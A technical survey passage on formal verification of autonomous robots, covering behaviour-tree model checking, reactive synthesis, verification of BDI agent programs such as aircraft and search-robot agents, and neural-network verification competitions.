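Serbinowska and colleagues describe BehaVerify, a tool that reads a behaviour tree, a model of its environment and the properties to check from one file and passes them to a model checker. BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, where a direct translation would use a step for every visit to a node, and it stores only the values that matter between ticks. On an artificial tree with 2,055 nodes, it checked a property in linear temporal logic in 154 seconds, and one in a branching logic, which can also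 state that some suitable run exists, in about two seconds. With one step per node, it exceeded its five-minute limit at 263 nodes for the linear property and at 519 for the branching one.

The number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a tree is to verify, however. The model of the 2,055-node tree had only about 8,200 states, because the tree had few variables. The model of a drone's tree with just over 30 nodes had about 7.5 million reachable states, because it also tracked the drone's position and height. Proving that the drone stayed within its height limits took 87 seconds. After the group rewrote the tree to store its memory in explicit variables, the model had about 95,000 reachable states and the proof took half a second.

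The drone example came from the work on the 2025 tool, which did not produce an answer on the height limit within five minutes for either style of tree. The comparison is only approximate because the two tools follow software libraries whose nodes behave differently, so the group could rebuild only the closest equivalent of the original tree.

BehaVerify also found a fault in the rebuilt tree, which contained nodes with memory. These nodes resume the child that was running in the previous tick and skip the ones before it. The group checked whether the drone starts to land whenever its battery is critical. In the counterexample, the charge became critical while the drone was carrying out a navigation action in response to a low battery. The tree resumed the navigation branch and skipped the battery checks, so the drone did not land. The small tree with exchanged branches fails in the same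 way, but the fault is harder to see here because the battery branch is in the right place. Serbinowska and colleagues say that the flaw is in the tree and not in either tool, and that the earlier work missed it because its specification did not require a battery check.

BehaVerify can also handle a leaf that contains a neural network, if the network's inputs take few enough values. In one test, a network steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. BehaVerify listed the network's output for all 10,000 possible inputs and included this table in the model. For each of two networks, the model checker proved in under a second that the drone never entered an obstacle. The proof that the drone always reached any goal outside the obstacles succeeded only for the network with perfect accuracy on its training data. The other network was 99.95% accurate, and the model checker found a run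 in which it stopped the drone forever.

These results assume that nothing in the environment changes during a tick and that every node returns immediately. BehaVerify also has no built-in way to specify how long an action takes. It generates both the model and the robot's Python code from the same file. The group has run such code on underwater vehicles and quadcopters, but it compares the code with the model by testing, not by proof.

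### Building the controller from its specification

Another of the group's examples is a drone that picks a direction at random in each tick. The model checker refutes the claim that the drone always eventually reaches its goal, because it might fly north and south forever. But it confirms that the goal remains reachable from every state. The drone only needs a good way of choosing its moves, which reactive synthesis can supply. A synthesis tool takes a temporal-logic specification and either constructs a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. Some of these tools produce behaviour trees.

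Synthesis treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. In each round the environment chooses the sensor readings and the robot responds with an action. The robot wins if the whole run satisfies the specification, and a strategy that wins against every possible environment is a correct controller.

For example, suppose a robot in a corridor must avoid contact with a person. In each round the person may step one metre closer, and the robot may then back away by one metre unless it has reached the wall behind it. The algorithm works backwards from contact. If the robot is against the wall and the person is one metre away, the robot has lost, because the person can take one more step. A robot against the wall has therefore also lost at any greater distance, because the person can keep stepping closer. Space behind the robot only delays contact, so no controller can guarantee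 that the robot avoids it.

The engineer then has to add an assumption, perhaps that people stop one metre short of a stationary robot. This makes the game winnable, but the robot can win by never moving. The specification must therefore also include a guarantee that requires the robot to do its work, such as "the robot always eventually reaches the dock". Engineers can use the same kind of game to build a shield, which replaces unsafe actions while the robot runs.

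Synthesising a controller is harder than checking a finished one. In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis from linear temporal logic in general can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Model checking takes only singly exponential time in that length, even in the worst case. The doubly exponential function 2 to the power 2ⁿ rises from about four billion at n = 5 to about 18 quintillion at n = 6.

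In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar described a cheaper fragment called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification says how the environment and the robot may start and which single steps each may take. It also lists assumptions a and guarantees g that must come true again and again:

(always eventually a₁ ∧ … ∧ always eventually aₘ) → (always eventually g₁ ∧ … ∧ always eventually gₙ)

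Many robot tasks fit this form. The rule "too close → eventually stopped" fits if the engineer adds a variable that records whether a stop is still outstanding. The algorithm takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of states in the game, so GR(1) avoids the slowdown caused by long formulas but not state explosion. In 2009 Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas used GR(1) to generate controllers for robots that move between regions of a map and react to what they sense on the way.

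A synthesised controller satisfies its specification by construction, but it may do so in a way the engineer did not intend. A controller produced by the GR(1) algorithm pursues its guarantees in turn. At each step, it either moves closer to fulfilling the current guarantee or stays among states in which some assumption remains unfulfilled. The second option also satisfies the specification, which requires the guarantees only if all the assumptions are fulfilled.

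Suppose a cart sometimes blocks the door to the charging dock. The engineer specifies that the robot must always eventually reach the dock, assuming that the staff always eventually clear the doorway. A robot that parks against the cart so that nobody can move the cart makes the assumption false, so it satisfies the specification without ever reaching the dock. A model checker given the same formula would accept its controller.

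Engineers can forbid this particular behaviour with an extra rule, but only if they anticipate it. In 2019 Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck published a general remedy, a version of the GR(1) algorithm whose controllers always leave the environment able to fulfil its assumptions. With such a controller, the robot has to leave room for the staff to move the cart. If they never move it, the assumption is false and the specification does not require the robot to reach the dock. The worst-case amount of computation grows at the same rate as for the usual algorithm.

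## Belief-desire-intention agents and the model checking of their programs

A BDI agent reacts to events, as a reactive robot does, but its response also depends on its goals. A low-battery warning might send a robot to its dock during a routine patrol but to the exit during a rescue. A model checker can examine the stored beliefs and goals behind each choice as well as the robot's actions.

The belief-desire-intention model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people make practical decisions. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, stress that the terms are metaphors and that nobody claims a program has beliefs or desires in the human sense. In an agent program, a belief is only a stored statement, such as altitude(1000).

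### The reasoning cycle

Many BDI languages descend from AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao published in 1996. An AgentSpeak program repeats a cycle, which Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, divide into three phases:

1. Sense. The agent collects percepts (the information from its sensors) and messages, and updates its beliefs. Every change of belief adds an event to a queue.
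2. Deliberate. The agent takes one event from the queue and finds the plans that apply to it. It selects one of these plans, which becomes a new intention or part of an existing one. It then chooses an intention to advance.
3. Act. The agent executes one step of that intention. The step may cause new events, which wait in the queue for later cycles.

Programmers write the plans in advance. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a plan. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, the guard is a condition that must hold before the plan can start, and the body is a list of actions and subgoals.

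The plan below is in Gwendolen, a descendant of AgentSpeak that its designers intended for verification. It comes from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, where a robot searches a grid of squares for an earthquake survivor:

    +!leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y),
                ~B area_empty, B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
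        <- +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1)

The trigger, +!leave, fires when the agent acquires the goal of being able to leave the area. The guard is in curly brackets, where B means "the agent believes" and ~ means "not". In the body, + adds a belief and - removes one.

Suppose the robot is in square (0,0) and its sensors detect nobody. The agent believes at(0,0), has no belief that a human is there, and has not yet concluded that the whole area is empty. Square (0,1) is unchecked, so the guard holds with X1 = 0 and Y1 = 1. Two other plans for the same goal do not apply, because one requires a human in the current square and the other requires the whole area to be empty. The agent therefore adopts this plan as an intention. It then records that (0,0) is empty, replaces the belief at(0,0) with at(0,1), and sends the command to move.

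The goal remains until the agent believes that it can leave, so the agent now selects a plan again. If its sensors detect a person in (0,1), the guard above fails and a different plan applies, which adds the belief "found". That belief triggers another plan, which sends the location to a second robot that lifts rubble.

A behaviour tree without memory repeats its checks at every tick, but a BDI agent tests a plan's guard only when it selects the plan. To respond to something halfway through a plan, the agent needs a second plan with its own trigger. Bordini and colleagues object that the connection between the two plans then exists only in the designer's mind. In their extended language, a plan for a goal can contain its own reactive rules, and the agent drops an intention as soon as its goal is met.

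### Running the agent inside a model checker

The group that analysed the Remote Agent first had to turn part of its code into a model. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids most of this work because it checks the agent program itself. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that this is the same code the agent will run in operation. Their example is a rover that inspects stored nuclear waste, whose decisions both the workers and the regulator need to trust.

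AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. PathFinder runs programs on its own virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch. The Gwendolen interpreter is written in Java, so PathFinder can run a Gwendolen agent and explore everything it might do.

The properties combine temporal logic with five operators for the state of the agent and its surroundings:

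- B f: the statement f follows from the agent's beliefs.
- G f: f is one of the agent's goals.
- I f: f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it.
- A f: the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent performed it.
- P f: f is a percept that is true in the simulated environment.

For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues verified that

always (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

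Whenever the agent believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

AJPF also needs an environment model, since the agent's choices depend on what it senses. Dennis and colleagues identify every percept the program can receive and use a model that supplies any combination at random. AJPF explores all the combinations, so the result holds whatever the sensors report, without a model of the collapsed building. This makes the state space large, and some counterexamples may depend on impossible inputs, such as a person who appears and disappears in every cycle.

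An engineer can rule out such inputs with explicit assumptions. Dennis and colleagues proved that if a robot on a grid of nine squares never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always in the square where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. A theorem prover derived from the earlier result and these assumptions that the robot finds the person. The proof fails without the last assumption because a moving person might never be in the same square as the robot.

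The second assumption can fail even if the motors work perfectly, because the plan above records the new position before it sends the command to move. The belief is therefore briefly false, and it may stay false if the robot gets stuck on rubble. The proof about the agent's reasoning is still correct, but the conclusion that the robot finds the person no longer follows.

The method has also exposed faults in a program not written with verification in mind. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe an agent that keeps a satellite on its path. If a broken fuel line pushes the satellite off course, the agent should switch valves and plan a route back. A failed attempt to prove that the satellite would eventually return to its path revealed several bugs. In one case, a request to move the satellite elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the agent tried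 to move to two places at once.

AJPF is slow, however. Dennis and colleagues note that checking a program by running it typically takes much longer than checking a separate model.

### Checking an aircraft agent against the Rules of the Air

The best-known application of AJPF is to pilotless aircraft. Aviation authorities certify a conventional aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. If an agent makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer has to show that those decisions are acceptable too. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues proposed starting with the Rules of the Air, which every British pilot must follow.

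The rules run to about 15,000 words, and many are ambiguous or depend on ideas such as what the other pilot intends. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* judges it impractical to formalise all of them. Webster and colleagues selected three that were clear and relevant to a simple flight:

- Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
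- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The group first wrote a simple reactive controller for SPIN, the model checker that had found the errors in the Remote Agent, and all three rules held. It then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans and checked it with AJPF. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the formulas for the agent:

always (B object_approaching → B direction_right)

always ((B changing_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬B direction_right)

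always (B taxiing → B taxi_clearance_given)

These formulas contain decisions about what the rules mean. "Told otherwise" covers instructions from a controller, signals on the ground and the pattern of other traffic. The first two rules can also conflict, because an aircraft about to turn left near an aerodrome may meet another head-on. The group resolved this in the SPIN version by applying the second rule only when no object was approaching.

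A literal reading can also be unsafe. A rule that prescribes a manoeuvre usually assumes that the pilot will not carry it out if it would cause a serious problem. Pilots call this judgement airmanship. For their 2014 study, Webster, Cameron and colleagues therefore interviewed experts and derived 15 airmanship requirements, which brought the total to 23 properties with the Rules of the Air. The agent, called the Executive, controlled a simulated aircraft from the airport ramp through take-off, cruise and landing. It queried its subsystems, such as air traffic control and the detect-and-avoid sensor, one at a time. This kept them from overwhelming it with information and reduced the number of states that AJPF had to explore.

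Random percepts are enough to check the taxiing rule, but they do not represent the distance between two aircraft. To verify a minimum separation of 500 feet, the group built a more explicit environment model that included distance and time. AJPF confirmed that the agent in this model always kept at least this distance from an intruding aircraft. The 500-foot figure comes from a rule about low flying. For flight in general, the rules require only that aircraft not come so close that they create a danger of collision. The group assumed that 500 feet was the least that could be safe and applied it to the whole flight.

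AJPF also showed that a version of the Executive violated one of the requirements. The group traced the cause, corrected the program and checked it again. The verified agent could then fly in a detailed flight simulator, and the group could use these simulations to test whether its environment model was accurate. All of this work used a virtual prototype, not a real aircraft.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares model checking an agent's program to checking that a human pilot obeys the rules. A pilot must demonstrate more than knowledge of the rules, and Fisher and colleagues call model checking necessary but not sufficient for confidence in an autonomous aircraft.

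### Correct choices and false beliefs

The three aircraft formulas contain only beliefs. Suppose the radio software misinterprets a message and the agent wrongly believes it has clearance to taxi. The aircraft then moves without permission, but the third formula still holds. Or suppose a controller orders a right turn and the radio fails. The agent does not believe it was told otherwise, so it turns left, which satisfies the second formula.

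Fisher, Dennis and Webster chose this kind of property deliberately. In their view, verification should show that an agent never selects an option that it believes will lead to something bad:

B(φ → eventually bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. The researchers give two reasons for this approach. First, nobody can model the real world precisely enough to be certain what an action will do. Second, they want to judge the agent somewhat as people judge one another, by whether it made the safest choice it could with the information it had. After an accident, investigators could then distinguish an agent that was misinformed from one that knew of the danger and went ahead.

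This distinction is useful to an investigator, but the formula is a weak guarantee on its own, because an agent that never forms a belief about danger satisfies it whatever the robot does. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that a complete case for safety must show both that the agent makes correct choices given its beliefs and that those beliefs are accurate and reliable. AJPF addresses the first requirement. The second depends on sensors and perception software, which need other methods.

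### Adding time and probability

Even with perfect perception, AJPF cannot show that a robot stops within half a second, because its logic can express "eventually" but has no clock. Gwendolen programs have no clock either. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) explains that actions in Gwendolen have no explicit duration. The program can only suspend an intention until the agent acquires a particular belief, such as the belief that the robot has arrived.

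One solution is to divide the work between two model checkers. For a platoon of road vehicles, Kamali and colleagues (2017) used AJPF to check the agent code that makes each vehicle's decisions. They modelled the timing of the whole platoon separately as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and checked that model with UPPAAL. The timed model is not the program that runs, so someone has to show that the two agree.

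Verifying probabilistic properties requires a different tool, such as the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Other researchers had already modified AJPF to export its models to PRISM, but Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, call AJPF a significant bottleneck because it has to execute every possible path to build its model. They designed a simplified agent language, LISA, whose programs translate directly into PRISM models.

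The programmer specifies how likely each action is to succeed and how many reasoning cycles it usually takes. If every event can trigger only one plan, the model of the agent is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to the others. PRISM can then calculate, for example, the probability that the robot reaches its dock. If two plans share a trigger, the model leaves the choice between them open, and PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probabilities across all possible ways of choosing. Suppose a robot has time for only one attempt at docking, and can drive to one dock with a success rate of 0.9 or to another with a success rate of 0.8. The lowest probability of docking is then 0.8 and the highest is 0.9. The agent can also query the model at runtime to compare the likely outcomes of its options.

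These results are only as accurate as the probabilities the programmer enters. LISA measures time in reasoning cycles, so an engineer must know how long each cycle takes to check a deadline of half a second. LISA also treats goals as a kind of belief, which keeps the model small but removes the distinction between goals and beliefs that AJPF's properties can express.

In the 2014 interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, the computer scientist Michael Fisher gave Muehlhauser an example of a property he wanted to verify: after someone asks a robot a question, the probability is at least 80% that within 30 seconds the robot believes it has received the request and intends to reply. At the time, his group could verify agents or probabilities, but not both together. Researchers had not studied combinations of so many logics in much detail, and Fisher said that even basic logical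 properties were difficult to verify.

### How many tests would a BDI program need?

If model checking is too slow, a developer may test the agent instead. In 2014 Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield calculated how many tests it would take to cover every possible run of a BDI program. They treated the program as a tree in which each goal has several plans and each plan contains actions and subgoals. Any action may fail, in which case its plan fails and the agent tries another plan for the same goal.

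Suppose that each goal has two applicable plans, and that each plan can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways. The agent may choose either plan first. The goal succeeds if the first plan succeeds, or if the first fails and the second succeeds, which gives

2s + 2sf

ways of succeeding. It fails only if both plans fail, which can happen in 2f² ways. A plan with a single action has s = 1 and f = 1, so a goal with two such plans can succeed in four ways and fail in two.

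The number of possible paths through a BDI program grows very quickly as its tree of goals and plans gets deeper. In a tree with three levels of goals, for example, each plan at the lowest level might have a single action, and each higher plan two subgoals, with one action before, one between and one after them. This program has only 62 actions, but it can succeed in about 6.3 trillion ways and fail in about 18 trillion. If the agent did not try a second plan after a failure, there would be 128 ways to succeed and 614 ways to fail. The ability to recover from failures, a main attraction of BDI agents, therefore makes it infeasible to test every path.

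The count covers an agent that pursues one goal. An agent with several intentions can also interleave their steps, and two intentions of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

Testers rarely try to cover every path, even in ordinary software. In 2017 Winikoff repeated the analysis with a weaker criterion, which requires the tests together to use every transition in the program at least once. This takes far fewer tests. In the example above, 62 actions have 124 possible outcomes, so at most 124 tests are needed to make every action succeed once and fail once. But tests that meet this criterion can miss a fault that depends on a particular order of events, like the deadlock in the Remote Agent.

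The path count does not show that model checking is infeasible either, because the number of different states matters more. If a thousand runs lead to the same state, a model checker needs to explore what follows only once. The number of states can also be large. In LISA, a state consists of the current beliefs, the current events and the agent's position in each plan. With ten possible beliefs and five plans of three actions each, there are up to 2³⁰ states, about a billion, though many may be unreachable.

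Developers who want to test a BDI agent in simulation often have to rewrite it for the simulator, and the two versions may then behave differently. To make tests more realistic, Baiardi and colleagues connected JaKtA, a BDI programming framework, to the Alchemist simulator, so that the same program can run unchanged in simulation and on real hardware.

Developers still have to decide how the simulator fits a reasoning cycle into simulated time. If the whole cycle is one event, nothing else can happen between a drone's sensing and its action, whereas if the phases are separate events, another drone can move in between. In a simulated task with several drones, Baiardi and colleagues found that this choice could produce misleading results, and that comparing the options helped reveal problems developers would otherwise have overlooked.

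Such simulations include time and movement, which AJPF leaves out when it supplies percepts at random, but they can't replace AJPF's exhaustive search. They can reveal when an agent reacts too late, even if all its decisions are correct.

### Keeping the agent small

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher said that the rules of a BDI agent stay fairly easy to understand as their number grows, but that methods for proving things about them scale less well. Verifying a very large agent is therefore likely to be infeasible. He proposes keeping the agent as small as possible and giving it only the high-level decisions. Separate modules handle motor control and route planning. The agent calls a planner when it needs one and chooses between the plans the planner returns. Fisher hoped a task that would take 100,000 nodes in a network might need only 1,000 rules, or even 100.

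However, this moves much of the difficulty into the other modules. In the satellite, a separate program turns numerical readings into the true-or-false statements that the agent uses. If its threshold is wrong, the agent receives a false belief and AJPF cannot detect the mistake. The planner may also contain bugs, as even leading planners do. A complete proof about a small agent may therefore cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

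The traditional way to verify a whole robot together is to describe it as a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which differential equations govern each state. Dennis and colleagues argue that this scales badly when the decisions are complex, because the model checker must recalculate the possible physical values each time it enters a state. To keep such models manageable, engineers often replace the decision-making with an arbitrary choice between all its possible outcomes. The tool may then report collisions that the real agent would have avoided. Splitting the robot up lets engineers analyse each part with a suitable method, but they must also show that the other parts satisfy the assumptions made in each proof.

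A small agent also takes less work to verify again. Stringer and colleagues consider a Mars rover that replaces a failing movement action with one it has learned. They assume that a change to the agent's plans generally requires a new verification, although they hope to identify cases where the whole system need not be checked again. In the more recent Safe-ROS architecture, the verified agent has an even smaller role. Other software controls the robot, and the agent stops it when it gets too close to an obstacle.

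## Deep neural networks: proving a property of the network itself

An engineer can read the plans of a BDI agent, but a trained network consists of numbers, and usually none of them corresponds to a rule such as "stop for people". The network is still an exact mathematical function, so an engineer can check what it outputs over a range of inputs. For a drone's small network, BehaVerify did this by listing the output for each of 10,000 possible inputs. Nobody can list every input from a camera, because even a colour image of only 32 by 56 pixels contains 5,376 values, and with 256 levels for each value, the number of possible images has almost 13,000 digits. Verifiers for neural networks therefore analyse infinitely many inputs at once.

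### The network and the query

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers, without loops. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for proving that networks are robust, define a common kind called the ReLU network. If zᵢ is the list of numbers that enters layer i, then

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ

zᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(ẑᵢ₊₁)

The first line computes weighted sums, using weights W and constants b learned in training. In the second line, ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative sum with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The last layer omits this step, and its sums are the network's output.

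A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the input. The network therefore consists of many linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive units (an activation pattern) that can occur.

The standard verification query concerns a region P of inputs and a set Q of unsafe outputs:

Is there an input x in P whose output f(x) lies in Q?

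If the verifier finds such an input, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in P. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a factory robot that must keep to a speed limit. In this case, P contains every possible sensor reading, and Q contains every speed command above the limit.

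### Why the query is NP-complete

Li and colleagues note that answering this query exactly is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one or proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAT ReLU benchmark, which shows where the difficulty comes from. The benchmark turns 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds.

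To build such a network, give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). One hidden unit can then test the clause above:

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

If every input is 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. Let the first output of the network be 1 minus the sum of all these units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs of 0.5 would cheat, because three halves satisfy any clause without choosing anything. A second output can detect this by adding up, for each variable,

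ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast, and nobody knows how to do that.

### A worked example

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

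y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The task is to prove that y is at most 0.6. Bound propagation passes the input range through the network one step at a time. With plain intervals, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 0.5. The second unit has the same output range, so their sum lies between 0 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 0.6.

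The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent. The first reaches 0.5 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, so they never both reach it for the same input. Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 removes the problem. In the lower half, x − 0.5 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 0.5. In the upper half, the second outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 0.5. In both cases y is at most 0.5, which proves the property.

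Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a unit's sum t lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Over this range, two straight lines enclose ReLU:

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line is 0.5x for the first unit and 0.5 − 0.5x for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 0.5, so it needs no split.

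The lower bound depends on α. With α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second, the bound is x − 0.5, which can be as low as −0.5. With the same α for both, the bound is 0, the true minimum. Good tools search for the values of α that give the tightest bounds.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer, so even the best lines may be too loose to prove the property. The verifier then uses branch and bound. It discards every case in which the bounds prove the property, stops if it finds a counterexample, and splits each remaining case in two. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on whether a unit is active or inactive, since the unit is exactly linear in either case. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs in small networks and units in large ones.

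Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete. Splitting on units makes it complete for ReLU networks, because once the verifier has fixed every unit as active or inactive, only a linear problem remains. But n units have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. In practice, the bounds often show that a unit is active or inactive over the whole region, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it, and many cases are settled after a few splits.

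### What the tools can solve

Researchers compare these tools each year at VNN-COMP, which began in 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and an incorrect result loses 150. Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

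In 2025, seven tools competed on 2,699 instances in the main track. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of them, or 95%, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. The winning rate was high partly because 1,080 of the instances involved small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. It solved 92% of the rest. Its total includes 1,082 instances in which it showed that the property was false.

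Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report similar success on a larger set of 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, an entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds but never splits, gives an idea of how far bounds alone can go. It solved 1,551 instances, fewer than half.

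The competition's networks range from about a hundred parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million, and from one input to 1.2 million. The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks show that neither number predicts the difficulty well:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
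| MetaRoom (indoor camera) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

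Most benchmarks use different instances each year, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable. The winner had no trouble with the largest network, partly because some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny but use more complicated functions than ReLU. Three of these benchmarks (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers) exclude images that a simple method could already verify, so their figures understate how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image.

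### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers have bugs and work with rounded numbers. In 2025 the organisers discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They therefore published one set of results that counted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when they replayed it, and another that allowed it to miss by up to a millionth.

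The choice of rule greatly affected the number of incorrect results. Under the strict rule, SobolBox had 55, NeuralSAT five and CORA two. Under the tolerant rule, SobolBox had 437, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT two. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. The winner had no incorrect results under either rule.

Some false proofs earned points under the strict rule. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contained only properties with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof almost certainly resulted from a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs there and CORA reported 18, and neither tool lost points. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so their results conflicted on at least 19 instances. NNV ranked first on that benchmark under the strict rule and last under the tolerant one.

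In 2026 the organisers changed the rule again, and the input of a counterexample must now lie exactly in P. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but only an exact one can overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this does not settle borderline cases, because their own reference run also rounds.

Even the winner had one incorrect result that year, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had designed to expose unsound verifiers. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and a new tool, Agate, had 955. Agate's developer blames its total partly on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The totals do not separate false alarms, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs, which could put an unsafe network on a robot.

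A tool's benchmark score can also be hard to interpret. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and Kaulen and colleagues had warned that this benchmark might not reveal unsound tools, because its designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers aim to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as the verified certificate checker does for planning problems.

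### Networks that advise aircraft

The 45 ACAS Xu networks generate turning advice to help an aircraft avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units, five inputs, such as the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds, and five outputs, one score for each possible piece of advice. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. Albarghouthi's example property is that if an intruder approaches from the left, the network should advise a right turn. P is then a range of distances, angles and speeds, and Q contains every output in which some other advice scores lowest. The proof covers every encounter of this kind, and an aviation expert can judge whether the property is the right one.

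When researchers first verified these properties, checking a single one could take days, and some runs never finished. In both 2025 and 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. At that limit, the whole analysis takes at most six hours, so an engineer could repeat it overnight after retraining the networks. The engineer also doesn't need to build a separate model of the program, which took weeks for the Remote Agent.

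The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. In 2026 a new benchmark tested the same family of networks for monotonicity, which concerns how the outputs for two related inputs compare. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties.

### No formula for a person

The property of the aircraft network is easy to write down because its inputs are physical quantities. A camera network receives only pixels, and nobody has a formula for the region P of all images that show a person. Albarghouthi points out that people train networks for such tasks because they cannot define the tasks mathematically.

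Most research therefore proves local robustness instead. The engineer takes one image x₀ with a known label c and a small number ε. P contains every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. The network gives each label a score, and the property holds if, for every image x in P and every other label j,

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0

Label c then always has the highest score. This gives the verifier a precise query without a definition of "person", because someone has labelled the one image.

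The proof covers only images close to that one, not an image of the same person one step to the left, because even a small shift changes many pixels by far more than ε. The engineer cannot make ε large enough to include such shifts, because P would then also contain images that show something else. Robustness is also not enough without accuracy. A network that outputs "no person" for every image never changes its output, so researchers usually count only the images that the network also labels correctly.

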